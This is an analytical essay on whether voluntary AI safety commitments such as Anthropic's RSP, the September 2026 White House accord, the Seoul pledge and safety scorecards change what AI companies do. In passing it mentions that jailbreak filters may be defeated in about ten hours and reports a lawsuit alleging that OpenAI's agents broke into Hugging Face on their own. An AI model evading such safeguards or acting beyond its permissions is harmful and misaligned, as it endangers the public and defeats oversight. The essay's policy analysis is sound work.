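Companies take voluntary measures partly to protect their reputation, so outsiders' responses affect what companies do. A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter complained that critics had been quick to say that RSPs didn't mean much. The reader argued that if campaigners dismiss a measure once a company has adopted it, they will struggle to make the next one look worthwhile. The reader agreed that RSPs were probably insufficient and that legislation would be much stronger, but wanted campaigners to reward steps in the right direction.

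A little algebra shows what kind of reward would work. Suppose a company can either announce a safeguard or actually build it, and that building it costs an extra amount *C*. Let *A* be what the company gains in reputation from the announcement alone, and *V* what it gains once outsiders have verified that the safeguard works. If the company cares only about money and reputation, it will build the safeguard when

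*V* − *A* > *C*.

If outsiders treat every safety measure as a trick, both *V* and *A* are zero, and the company gains nothing by building the safeguard. If they praise every measure, *V* and *A* are equal, and the company does best by announcing the safeguard without building it. Both responses fail because they don't distinguish a company that did the work from one that only talked about it. Real companies have other motives, including staff who want the safeguard for its own sake, but those staff will find it easier to persuade management if the work brings some outside recognition.

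The practical rule is to give credit for verified actions and treat announcements as promises to check later. When an action costs a company a great deal, as a long delay to a profitable model would, praise is unlikely to make up for the loss.

The pledge to let in outside evaluators is a good test of the rule. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Neither company had yet done anything that deserved much credit. In October Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

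Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was removed.

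This agreement deserves considerably more credit than the September promise, since people outside the company now have the access and the right to publish. But METR didn't immediately respond to Reuters, so the terms rested on Anthropic's account that day. The agreement also doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safe, though METR's assessments may help establish whether they are. And it covers only one evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish.

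OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this because the assessors were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to appoint them, but noted that they lack the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Critics can fairly credit OpenAI for the agreements while criticising the missing access. If critics mentioned only the broken promise, OpenAI would look worse than a rival that had promised nothing and appointed nobody. Companies that promise nothing should therefore also be criticised for lacking the safeguard.

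Promises are easier to check when they have deadlines. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also said that they "will aim" to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by the end of January, which is a weaker promise. It will be easy to confirm that an auditor has been hired, but the value of the audit will depend on what the auditor may see and publish.

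Verification has its own conflicts of interest. Companies choose their evaluators, and Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the people who might review the company. Those employees could also become major donors to the nonprofits that do the reviewing. A ban on evaluators holding Anthropic shares would not address these conflicts. Scrutiny by a public authority would reduce them, which is one reason people who defend voluntary measures also want law.

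### Whether the view lends companies credibility

The critics' charge of false reassurance applies to this position too, because it can make dangerous companies look trustworthy. Carlsmith worried that his move to Anthropic would encourage too much trust in the company, and he published his criticisms of it partly to limit that.

Anthropic's first RSP supports the charge, because employees had made it sound firmer than it was. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had warned them that they could not achieve the promised security against state-backed hackers, and says they dismissed him. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing.

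The mistake here was to give credit for a promise. Under the stricter rule, outsiders would have credited Anthropic for the safeguards it built and withheld judgement on the pause. But even a safeguard that exists can earn too much credit. The same commenter guessed that about ten hours' work is enough to jailbreak nearly any model, so Anthropic's filters would barely slow down a serious attacker, though he admitted that he had thought about the question for only about five hours. If he is right, Anthropic deserves credit for building the filters but little for reducing the risk of an attack, so an evaluator needs to test both whether a safeguard exists and how much it reduces the risk.

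Companies also use their good conduct to gain influence. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent pauses while calling for stricter rules. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Axios. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that Amodei's proposals would burden small companies with costs that only large ones could afford. Whether Sacks is right depends on what the rules would cost and whom they would cover, not on Anthropic's six-week delay. Lawmakers can give the company credit for the delay and still reject its draft of the law.

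Karnofsky thinks the new RSP gives a more honest picture because it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep risks low. Regulators might conclude the industry-wide recommendations are empty, since Anthropic won't follow them on its own. They might also conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies. Karnofsky believes this is true, and a policy that leads regulators to see it is less likely to reassure them falsely.

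The Center for AI Safety and Karnofsky also disagree about where campaigners should put their effort. The Center argued in *AI Safety Newsletter #36* that campaigning for RSPs had brought diminishing returns since the White House pledge of 2023. Karnofsky thinks people worried about AI put too much effort into seeking regulation and too little into changing what companies do. Both want regulation, so they mainly disagree about how likely it is to pass and how much companies would do in the meantime.

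### What would show the view to be wrong

The case would fail if voluntary measures did not change what companies do. Karnofsky concedes that if a company adopts a policy only to look good, the policy will probably have little effect and the company will drop it once it becomes expensive. He relies on some companies having staff who believe in the policy, and on other companies then feeling pressure to match the results. He therefore wants people to compare the risk reports and roadmaps that companies publish, not only the wording of their policies. If rivals keep publishing perfunctory reports and don't lose recruits or customers over it, the pressure he expects does not exist.

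Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. He expected them to help, but said he wasn't an expert on policy. He had mostly supported them where the likely alternative was less action. If a bill lost the support it needed to pass because legislators decided that the companies' promises made it unnecessary, that would be strong evidence against his expectation.

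The arrangements for outside evaluators could also fail publicly. Anthropic's redactions might keep readers from understanding a serious fault that METR had found, or METR might lose its access after publishing unwelcome findings. Outsiders would then have no reliable way to tell a real safeguard from an advertised one, and rewarding companies for safety would mostly reward good publicity.

Carlsmith's own doubts are about a much more expensive decision. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the AI race altogether and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

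## The case for self-regulation in place of new law

Karnofsky and Carlsmith want AI companies to reduce risk voluntarily while governments work on laws. The Trump administration and some free-market advocates also value voluntary safeguards, but as a reason not to legislate. Both groups will approve if a company hires a capable outside evaluator. Karnofsky hopes this will make it easier for lawmakers to require the same of every company, while a defender of self-regulation concludes that a legal requirement is no longer needed.

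Supporters of self-regulation mainly oppose new safety duties for developers, and hardly any of them want AI companies to be free of all law. Some would welcome a federal law that overrides the states. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised a federal framework under which states would keep enforcing existing laws that protect children and communities but would not set their own standards for AI.

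### The arguments against new law

The companies know their models best. On the day he signed an accord with six of them in September 2026, Trump said it was very hard for anyone else to "get into these models" because they are so complex, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company's engineers know how they trained a model, often see its faults first, and can change a safeguard without waiting for legislators. This is a good reason to let companies choose how to make a model safe, but a weaker reason to let them choose whether to do so, because a company can know how to fix a fault and still not want to pay for it.

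Rules also go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. When the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the White House commitments of 2023, it said that governments and companies can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at Cato, warned in the Washington Examiner that if the administration gave up its light touch now, it would probably impose even harsher rules once more powerful models arrived.

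David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, also thinks the technology moves very quickly, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026) that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", that serious safety challenges are close, and that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* suggests a way to reconcile the two views. A law could require companies to have effective controls and independent tests, and leave the technical details to them. Such a law would probably last longer than one specifying how to build a model, so the speed of AI is a strong argument against detailed rules but not against every rule.

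Existing law covers some of the harm. David Sacks, the president's adviser, told Amodei and Altman in a post on 13 September that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse the models. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it violated a computer-fraud law.

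Sacks also objected to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". If a regulator had approved a model, the company might use the approval in court to avoid paying the people it had hurt. Legislators could prevent this by stating in the law that approval is no defence, but Sacks is right that a badly written law could leave victims worse off.

Existing law has gaps, though. Anthropic told investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm caused by its chatbots, so neither the company nor its victims can easily tell what it would owe. The OpenAI case, one of the best current examples of existing law being applied to AI, also relies partly on the kind of new law that this view opposes. The plaintiffs cite a recent law on frontier AI to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

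Sacks suspects the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit themselves at the expense of smaller rivals. The blog AI Central reports in *Incumbent Advantage* that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. But the blog makes the same complaint about the September accord. If Congress turned it into law, the six signatories would have helped write the rules, and smaller developers would have to build the teams the big ones already have. Self-regulation doesn't remove this problem, because the largest companies usually write industry standards too, while a legislature can at least exempt small developers.

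Supporters of self-regulation also worry about China. Trump says that unbridled AI development is key to beating China, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement to slow down. This is an argument against any delay, since a six-week pause delays the United States equally whether a company chose it or a regulator ordered it. The argument favours self-regulation only if companies left to themselves would pause less, and in that case the country moves faster by accepting more risk. It also has little force against rules that barely slow companies down, such as a duty to report accidents.

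Altman called for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to the L.A. Times. Every society accepts some harm from cars and medicines, so the idea isn't outrageous. The newspaper's columnist objected to letting people like Altman decide how much harm is acceptable. That objection is strong when the people harmed have no say in the decision and no share of the revenue.

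### "Go ahead"

Sacks wrote his post after Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier" and Altman agreed. In it, he told them to go ahead. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most capable models, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He also thought slowing down would be good for business, since the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. He expected it to earn the companies goodwill for the next conversation about regulation, and said that if they didn't slow down, the public would know they had wanted rules to protect themselves from competitors.

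Sacks's test is useful because it asks the companies to do what they say is necessary before they ask for power over others. Anthropic's delay in November supports part of it, since the company needed no permission and investors didn't punish it. But the delay lasted only six weeks, which is too short to show what a company would do if waiting meant losing its lead. The test also treats a company that won't pause alone as insincere, when it may believe a pause would work only if its rivals joined.

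Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to "agree not to build it", but he also dismissed their request for relief from antitrust law. Antitrust authorities might well investigate an agreement between two dominant competitors to hold back a product. Following his advice is legally safer if each company slows down separately, but that is also when each risks losing the most to the other.

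This disagreement stems from another about how dangerous AI is. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right and most failures are unreliable products that annoy their buyers, pressure from customers and lawsuits can correct many of them, but it is much less useful against a disaster that kills many people who never bought the product.

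### The White House accord of September 2026

The administration's first voluntary scheme of 2026 was a framework for evaluating advanced models, which Trump ordered on 2 June. The White House said in August that the framework was finished, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Cato Institute, which advocates light regulation, published Londoño's judgement in *Cato's Londoño* that a voluntary and unpublished framework "won't reassure anyone".

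The administration published its next agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Six companies joined him. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google, while Elon Musk signed for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. The text is only 308 words long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company should have:

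1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
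4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them.

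The accord has no penalties, and no government agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), it was an attempt to avoid new government rules while responding to public concern about AI. It was also a change for an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Sacks, who attended the White House lunch that produced the accord, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

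The signatories didn't all mean the same thing by signing. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing they would ever do, and Amodei has since called for legislation. The line about codification let both people who wanted a law and people who hoped to avoid one sign the accord.

### The deadlines of December and January

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. SpaceX attended on behalf of Musk's AI business. CNA (2026) carried a Reuters report that quotes the White House statement, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) also covers the roadmaps.

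| Deadline | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, so that models don't enter systems in unexpected ways | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Produce roadmaps for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks | "commitments" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | "committed to" |
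| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" |

The White House used the words "committed to" and "will aim to", while the others come from the reporters. A company without minimum standards by the end of January will have broken a commitment, but if its board committee hasn't met by then, it can say it tried. Faisal applies "will aim" to the measures in general, but in the passages Reuters quotes, it refers to the board meeting.

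As the National Law Review points out, a company may have enormous financial reasons to release a model even when tests have found unresolved risks, and a board committee gives directors a chance to hear about those risks. An auditor's warning may achieve little if it goes only to the managers who want to release the model.

The deadlines are also incomplete. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but they have no deadline for finishing an audit or putting all the safeguards into practice. The White House has not defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover. Still, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting also gave outsiders something to check.

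### What Cato leaves open

The Cato Institute published the most careful case for the accord on 13 October. In it, Londoño called the accord a path towards a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. He liked its flexibility, the free choice of auditors and the prospect of FTC penalties for broken promises. But he left open what part the government should play and whether the arrangement would last.

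This argument depends heavily on the FTC, because without it a company that breaks a promise faces little more than embarrassment. But Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse. The agency has been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over how they disclose and contain incidents, so it is willing to act. Whether it could enforce the accord depends partly on the wording, since it is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one.

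A week later, Londoño (2026) raised the opposite worry about government in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warning that the state's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free speech. This complicates the case for informal agreements, because when an accord is vague and the president can reward or punish its signatories in other ways, officials can decide afterwards what a company promised. A statute that sets out the duties and lets companies appeal to a court can protect them from that.

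The accord may not last, because it depends on political support. Trump had dismissed fears of AI doom as "a hoax" before he endorsed audits. Eastland reports a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI rules. A later government could ignore the accord or replace it with something tougher, and a company's next chief executive could withdraw from it.

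### Objections to the accord, and the replies

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, judged the accord by the legal standard for the committee's agreements. Those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and he thought the accord left all of that work to others. The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. He found a definite "will" only in the promise to hold regular meetings.

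Defenders can point to the end of the accord, where the signatories say their companies are committed to the controls and audits. They can also cite the December deadlines, which turned some of the vague language into steps outsiders can verify. These points partly answer the objection about verification, but nobody gained the power to enforce anything.

The companies also control the audits. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, complained that they remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories set no qualifications for auditors, no rules on independence and no testing methods, and they didn't promise to publish the results. The National Law Review finds these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement, and notes that an auditor chosen by the company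 can still do a meaningful review. It also compares the accord to the audits that banks and public companies undergo. That comparison supports the critics' case at least as much, since the law requires those audits and regulates the auditors.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has a more basic objection. He argues that the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions, so only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the harm. Huang answers that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". That is often true of faults that drive customers away, but safety and a new product did conflict when OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

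The Atlantic Council, in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Defenders of self-regulation could reply that the companies should first have a chance to show what they can do. Whether they meet the deadlines will be a poor test, since a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor.

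## Whether voluntary measures change what companies do

If Meta hires an external auditor by the end of 2026, it will have kept a promise it made under the White House accord. But the public may not learn what the auditor examined, and Meta might have hired one without the accord. Judging a voluntary measure therefore means asking whether the company did what it said, whether outsiders can tell, and how what it did differs from what it would have done without the measure. That difference is the measure's counterfactual effect.

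Most published research measures whether companies kept their promises, because that is easier to observe than what they would otherwise have done. But a kept promise achieves nothing if the company promised only what it was already doing, and a company that misses an ambitious target may still have done much more than it would have without one.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of whether companies kept the pledge they gave the White House in 2023. The pledge contains eight commitments, and 16 companies had signed it by July 2024. The researchers turned phrases from its text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the commitment to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children became four indicators. A company received a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed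 it had met.

Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They counted only what companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports, so the scores don't describe current practice.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores also varied a great deal from one commitment to another:

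| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermark AI content or record its origin | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models in search of faults (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% |
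| Secure model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper's summary gives the lower figure for model weights and says that 11 companies scored zero. Its detailed tables give 23% and ten zeros, because they show Palantir with full marks. Model weights were the companies' weakest result under either figure.

The high score for watermarking is misleading because only eight of the 16 companies developed models that produce sound or images, and the others received the points automatically. The eight still averaged 84%. Every company also received a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

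A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not publish the details, since they could help a thief. Some zeros also went to companies that hardly develop models and had few weights to guard. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had met each indicator on weight security with public evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. Companies have less excuse for not disclosing red-teaming, because saying that they tested their models internally reveals little. Only seven had published evidence that they did.

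A point isn't proof of good conduct either. OpenAI received one for limiting access to its model weights because it had published a description of its controls. Yet William Saunders had told the Senate that employees could have got round them. Both accounts may be true, if OpenAI fixed the problem or described a rule that it didn't enforce well. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta received its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

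### Why the high scorers don't settle the matter

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. It would be easy to conclude that signing early made companies behave better. But the gap of 24 points has two possible components:

gap in scores = effect of signing earlier + difference that existed already.

Nobody can work out the size of each effect, because Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once and have no scores from before the pledge. The extra time is unlikely to explain much, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish their documents. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better than the second group's did.

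The same problem arises when comparing members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the other companies. The Forum's six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet their commitments, so membership may have helped. But its members include the largest developers, which had more staff to do safety work and more models to report on. The study also includes no companies that refused to sign, to compare with those that did.

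According to the scores, all 16 companies kept their promise to report what their models can do, but the promise probably didn't change their behavior much. Such reports also serve as advertising, and Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly encourages them.

They recommend that future commitments say precisely what a company must do and what evidence would be enough to show it has done so. They want each commitment to suit the company's role, so that a firm with no models of its own doesn't promise to guard model weights. They also want the public to be able to check the results. For example, a company could publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what it did under each commitment and what it changed. They praise Anthropic for a web page that links each of its commitments to specific actions.

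Outsiders would still need to check such reports. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it had kept the pledge, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is easier to check, because the companies that signed it agreed to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them all. One early commentator complained in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that people noticed which companies had a framework but paid almost no attention to what it said or whether the companies followed it.

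Companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve frameworks were public, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. That left eight of the twenty companies without the kind of framework METR was looking for.

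METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contain. All of them describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. If testers don't do this, they can miss a dangerous ability, and the company then won't apply the safeguards that depend on the test.

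METR compared the wording of the policies and didn't investigate whether companies follow them. The wording also changes quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and *Published company policies* now lists five newer versions, up to 3.4.

The Seoul summit pledge probably made some companies publish a framework, or at least publish it sooner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit, so the pledge did not cause those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all published theirs around the Paris summit, just as the pledge fell due, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. These dates do not show whether the companies then treated their models differently.

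This kind of evidence is becoming harder to find. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a company that publishes or improves one now may simply be obeying the law.

### The grades of July 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best from A to F, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

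| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | Published a framework | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | C | C |
| Meta | yes | yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | yes | no | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | D− | D− |
| xAI | yes | yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | no | no | F | F |
| Mistral | yes | no | F | F |

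Signing the Seoul pledge alone made little visible difference. Z.ai signed and Alibaba didn't, but they have the same grades. So do Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which didn't. Even a published framework may not constrain a company much. According to the reviewers, xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about releasing the model.

The overall grades are less useful for judging whether companies keep their promises, because the index also covers many things they never promised. One indicator, for example, records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could keep every promise and still receive a poor grade. For the same reason, Anthropic's C+ doesn't show a decline from the 80% it scored on the White House pledge.

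Comparisons with the institute's previous edition are more reliable, since 35 of the indicators and most of the reviewers stayed the same. Since the winter of 2025, Meta has risen from D to D+, OpenAI has slipped from C+ to C, and xAI has dropped from D to F. But the two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may have lowered some grades. xAI also didn't answer the survey this time, which may partly explain its drop.

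The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are true. Anthropic said in the survey that most of its framework was fully in operation. Outside reviewers could confirm or dispute such a claim, but the experts found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that some external testing finished only after its staff were already using the model widely.

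These findings predate the agreements on outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI made in the autumn, so the next edition may be more favorable on that point. The index also reported that four leading companies had weakened their pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

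### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

None of these scorecards can show what a company would have done without its promises, because that requires knowing how the company made its decisions. The best-documented account comes from Holden Karnofsky and concerns the safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025.

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3. Under the version of the RSP then in force, which METR quotes, a model needed stronger safeguards once it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to make the model much harder to jailbreak for that kind of help. It also had to protect the model's weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters.

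In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard against these uses, largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks. He also credits the policy with getting other departments to cooperate. His strong impression is that resisting jailbreaks would otherwise have received much less attention, because it is an odd goal for a business.

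Anthropic adopted the policy because its leaders already worried about such weapons, and the same worry might have led them to build the filters anyway. Karnofsky would reply that concern alone isn't enough when so many teams have to cooperate, which is plausible given how large organisations work. But an internal order from the chief executive might have achieved some of the same coordination without a public policy, and we can't tell from Karnofsky's account how much making the policy public added.

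He also separates whether the policy had an effect from whether that effect was worthwhile. He concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time, although the classifier work was fairly quick. The potential harm, AI helping novices make weapons, is also not in the worst category he has in mind.

Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and capacity faster, which he considers good. It also led the company to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, especially through egress bandwidth controls, which limit how much data can leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so these controls make them slower to steal. Karnofsky thinks the controls were a reasonable bet but worries that they drew effort away from many dull improvements that would have made the company safer against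 all kinds of attack.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed it had to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such people, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met this lower standard without the bandwidth controls. The policy clearly changed what people worked on, but Karnofsky isn't sure it made the company safer than other uses of the same effort would have. The disagreement among the employees who had to carry out this commitment also supports the advice to word commitments precisely.

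Karnofsky's last piece of evidence is the published safeguards report. He says staff were wary of loosening the filters or exempting individual customers because they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. He adds that the company could still make a change when it had a good reason. He doesn't say how many proposals staff dropped or how many went ahead with an explanation, so the effect could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

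All of this comes from an insider with a large personal stake in Anthropic. He is more believable because he reports failures of a policy he helped devise, but those failures also helped his argument, since he was writing to explain why Anthropic was replacing the policy. His claim about the classifiers most needs outside support because it is his main evidence that such policies work.

To test how hard the filters are to defeat, outsiders can pay skilled people to attack them. The ten-hour guess by a commenter on Karnofsky's post can't replace such a test. In their July 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", although they graded it higher on risk assessment than most of its rivals. When Karnofsky wrote in February, Anthropic's only experience of outside review was a partial pilot covering one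 of its four types of threat, and a review of its latest risk report was under way.

But even a perfect test of the filters would not show whether Anthropic would have built them without the policy. The company's own records would be better evidence, because they could show when it assigned people to the classifiers, what reasons managers gave at the time, and which requests to weaken the filters it refused. METR's staff may be able to see some of these records, but without access to customer data, they may not be able to see many of the exemption requests.

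## Whether companies keep commitments that become costly

Anthropic's ASL-3 filters took up staff time and annoyed some customers, but the company could manage that. Stopping work on a new model would be a much greater sacrifice. Anthropic once promised to do that if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it ever had to act on it. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training anyway, mostly without a written promise that required it.

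### How Anthropic's pause commitment ended

In its first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models before it could follow the safety procedures they required. The commitment had an escape clause from the beginning, which later became broader, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk from all AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

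Anthropic also relaxed several smaller requirements, which it lists in its public history of the policy. After the first year, it reported four minor lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. That promise would have come due two months later, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. That same month, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are sensible. On insiders, for instance, few employees could steal a model, and the danger Anthropic had in mind came mainly from large numbers of outside users. But a company's larger promises are harder to believe when it keeps adjusting its requirements around the time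 they come due.

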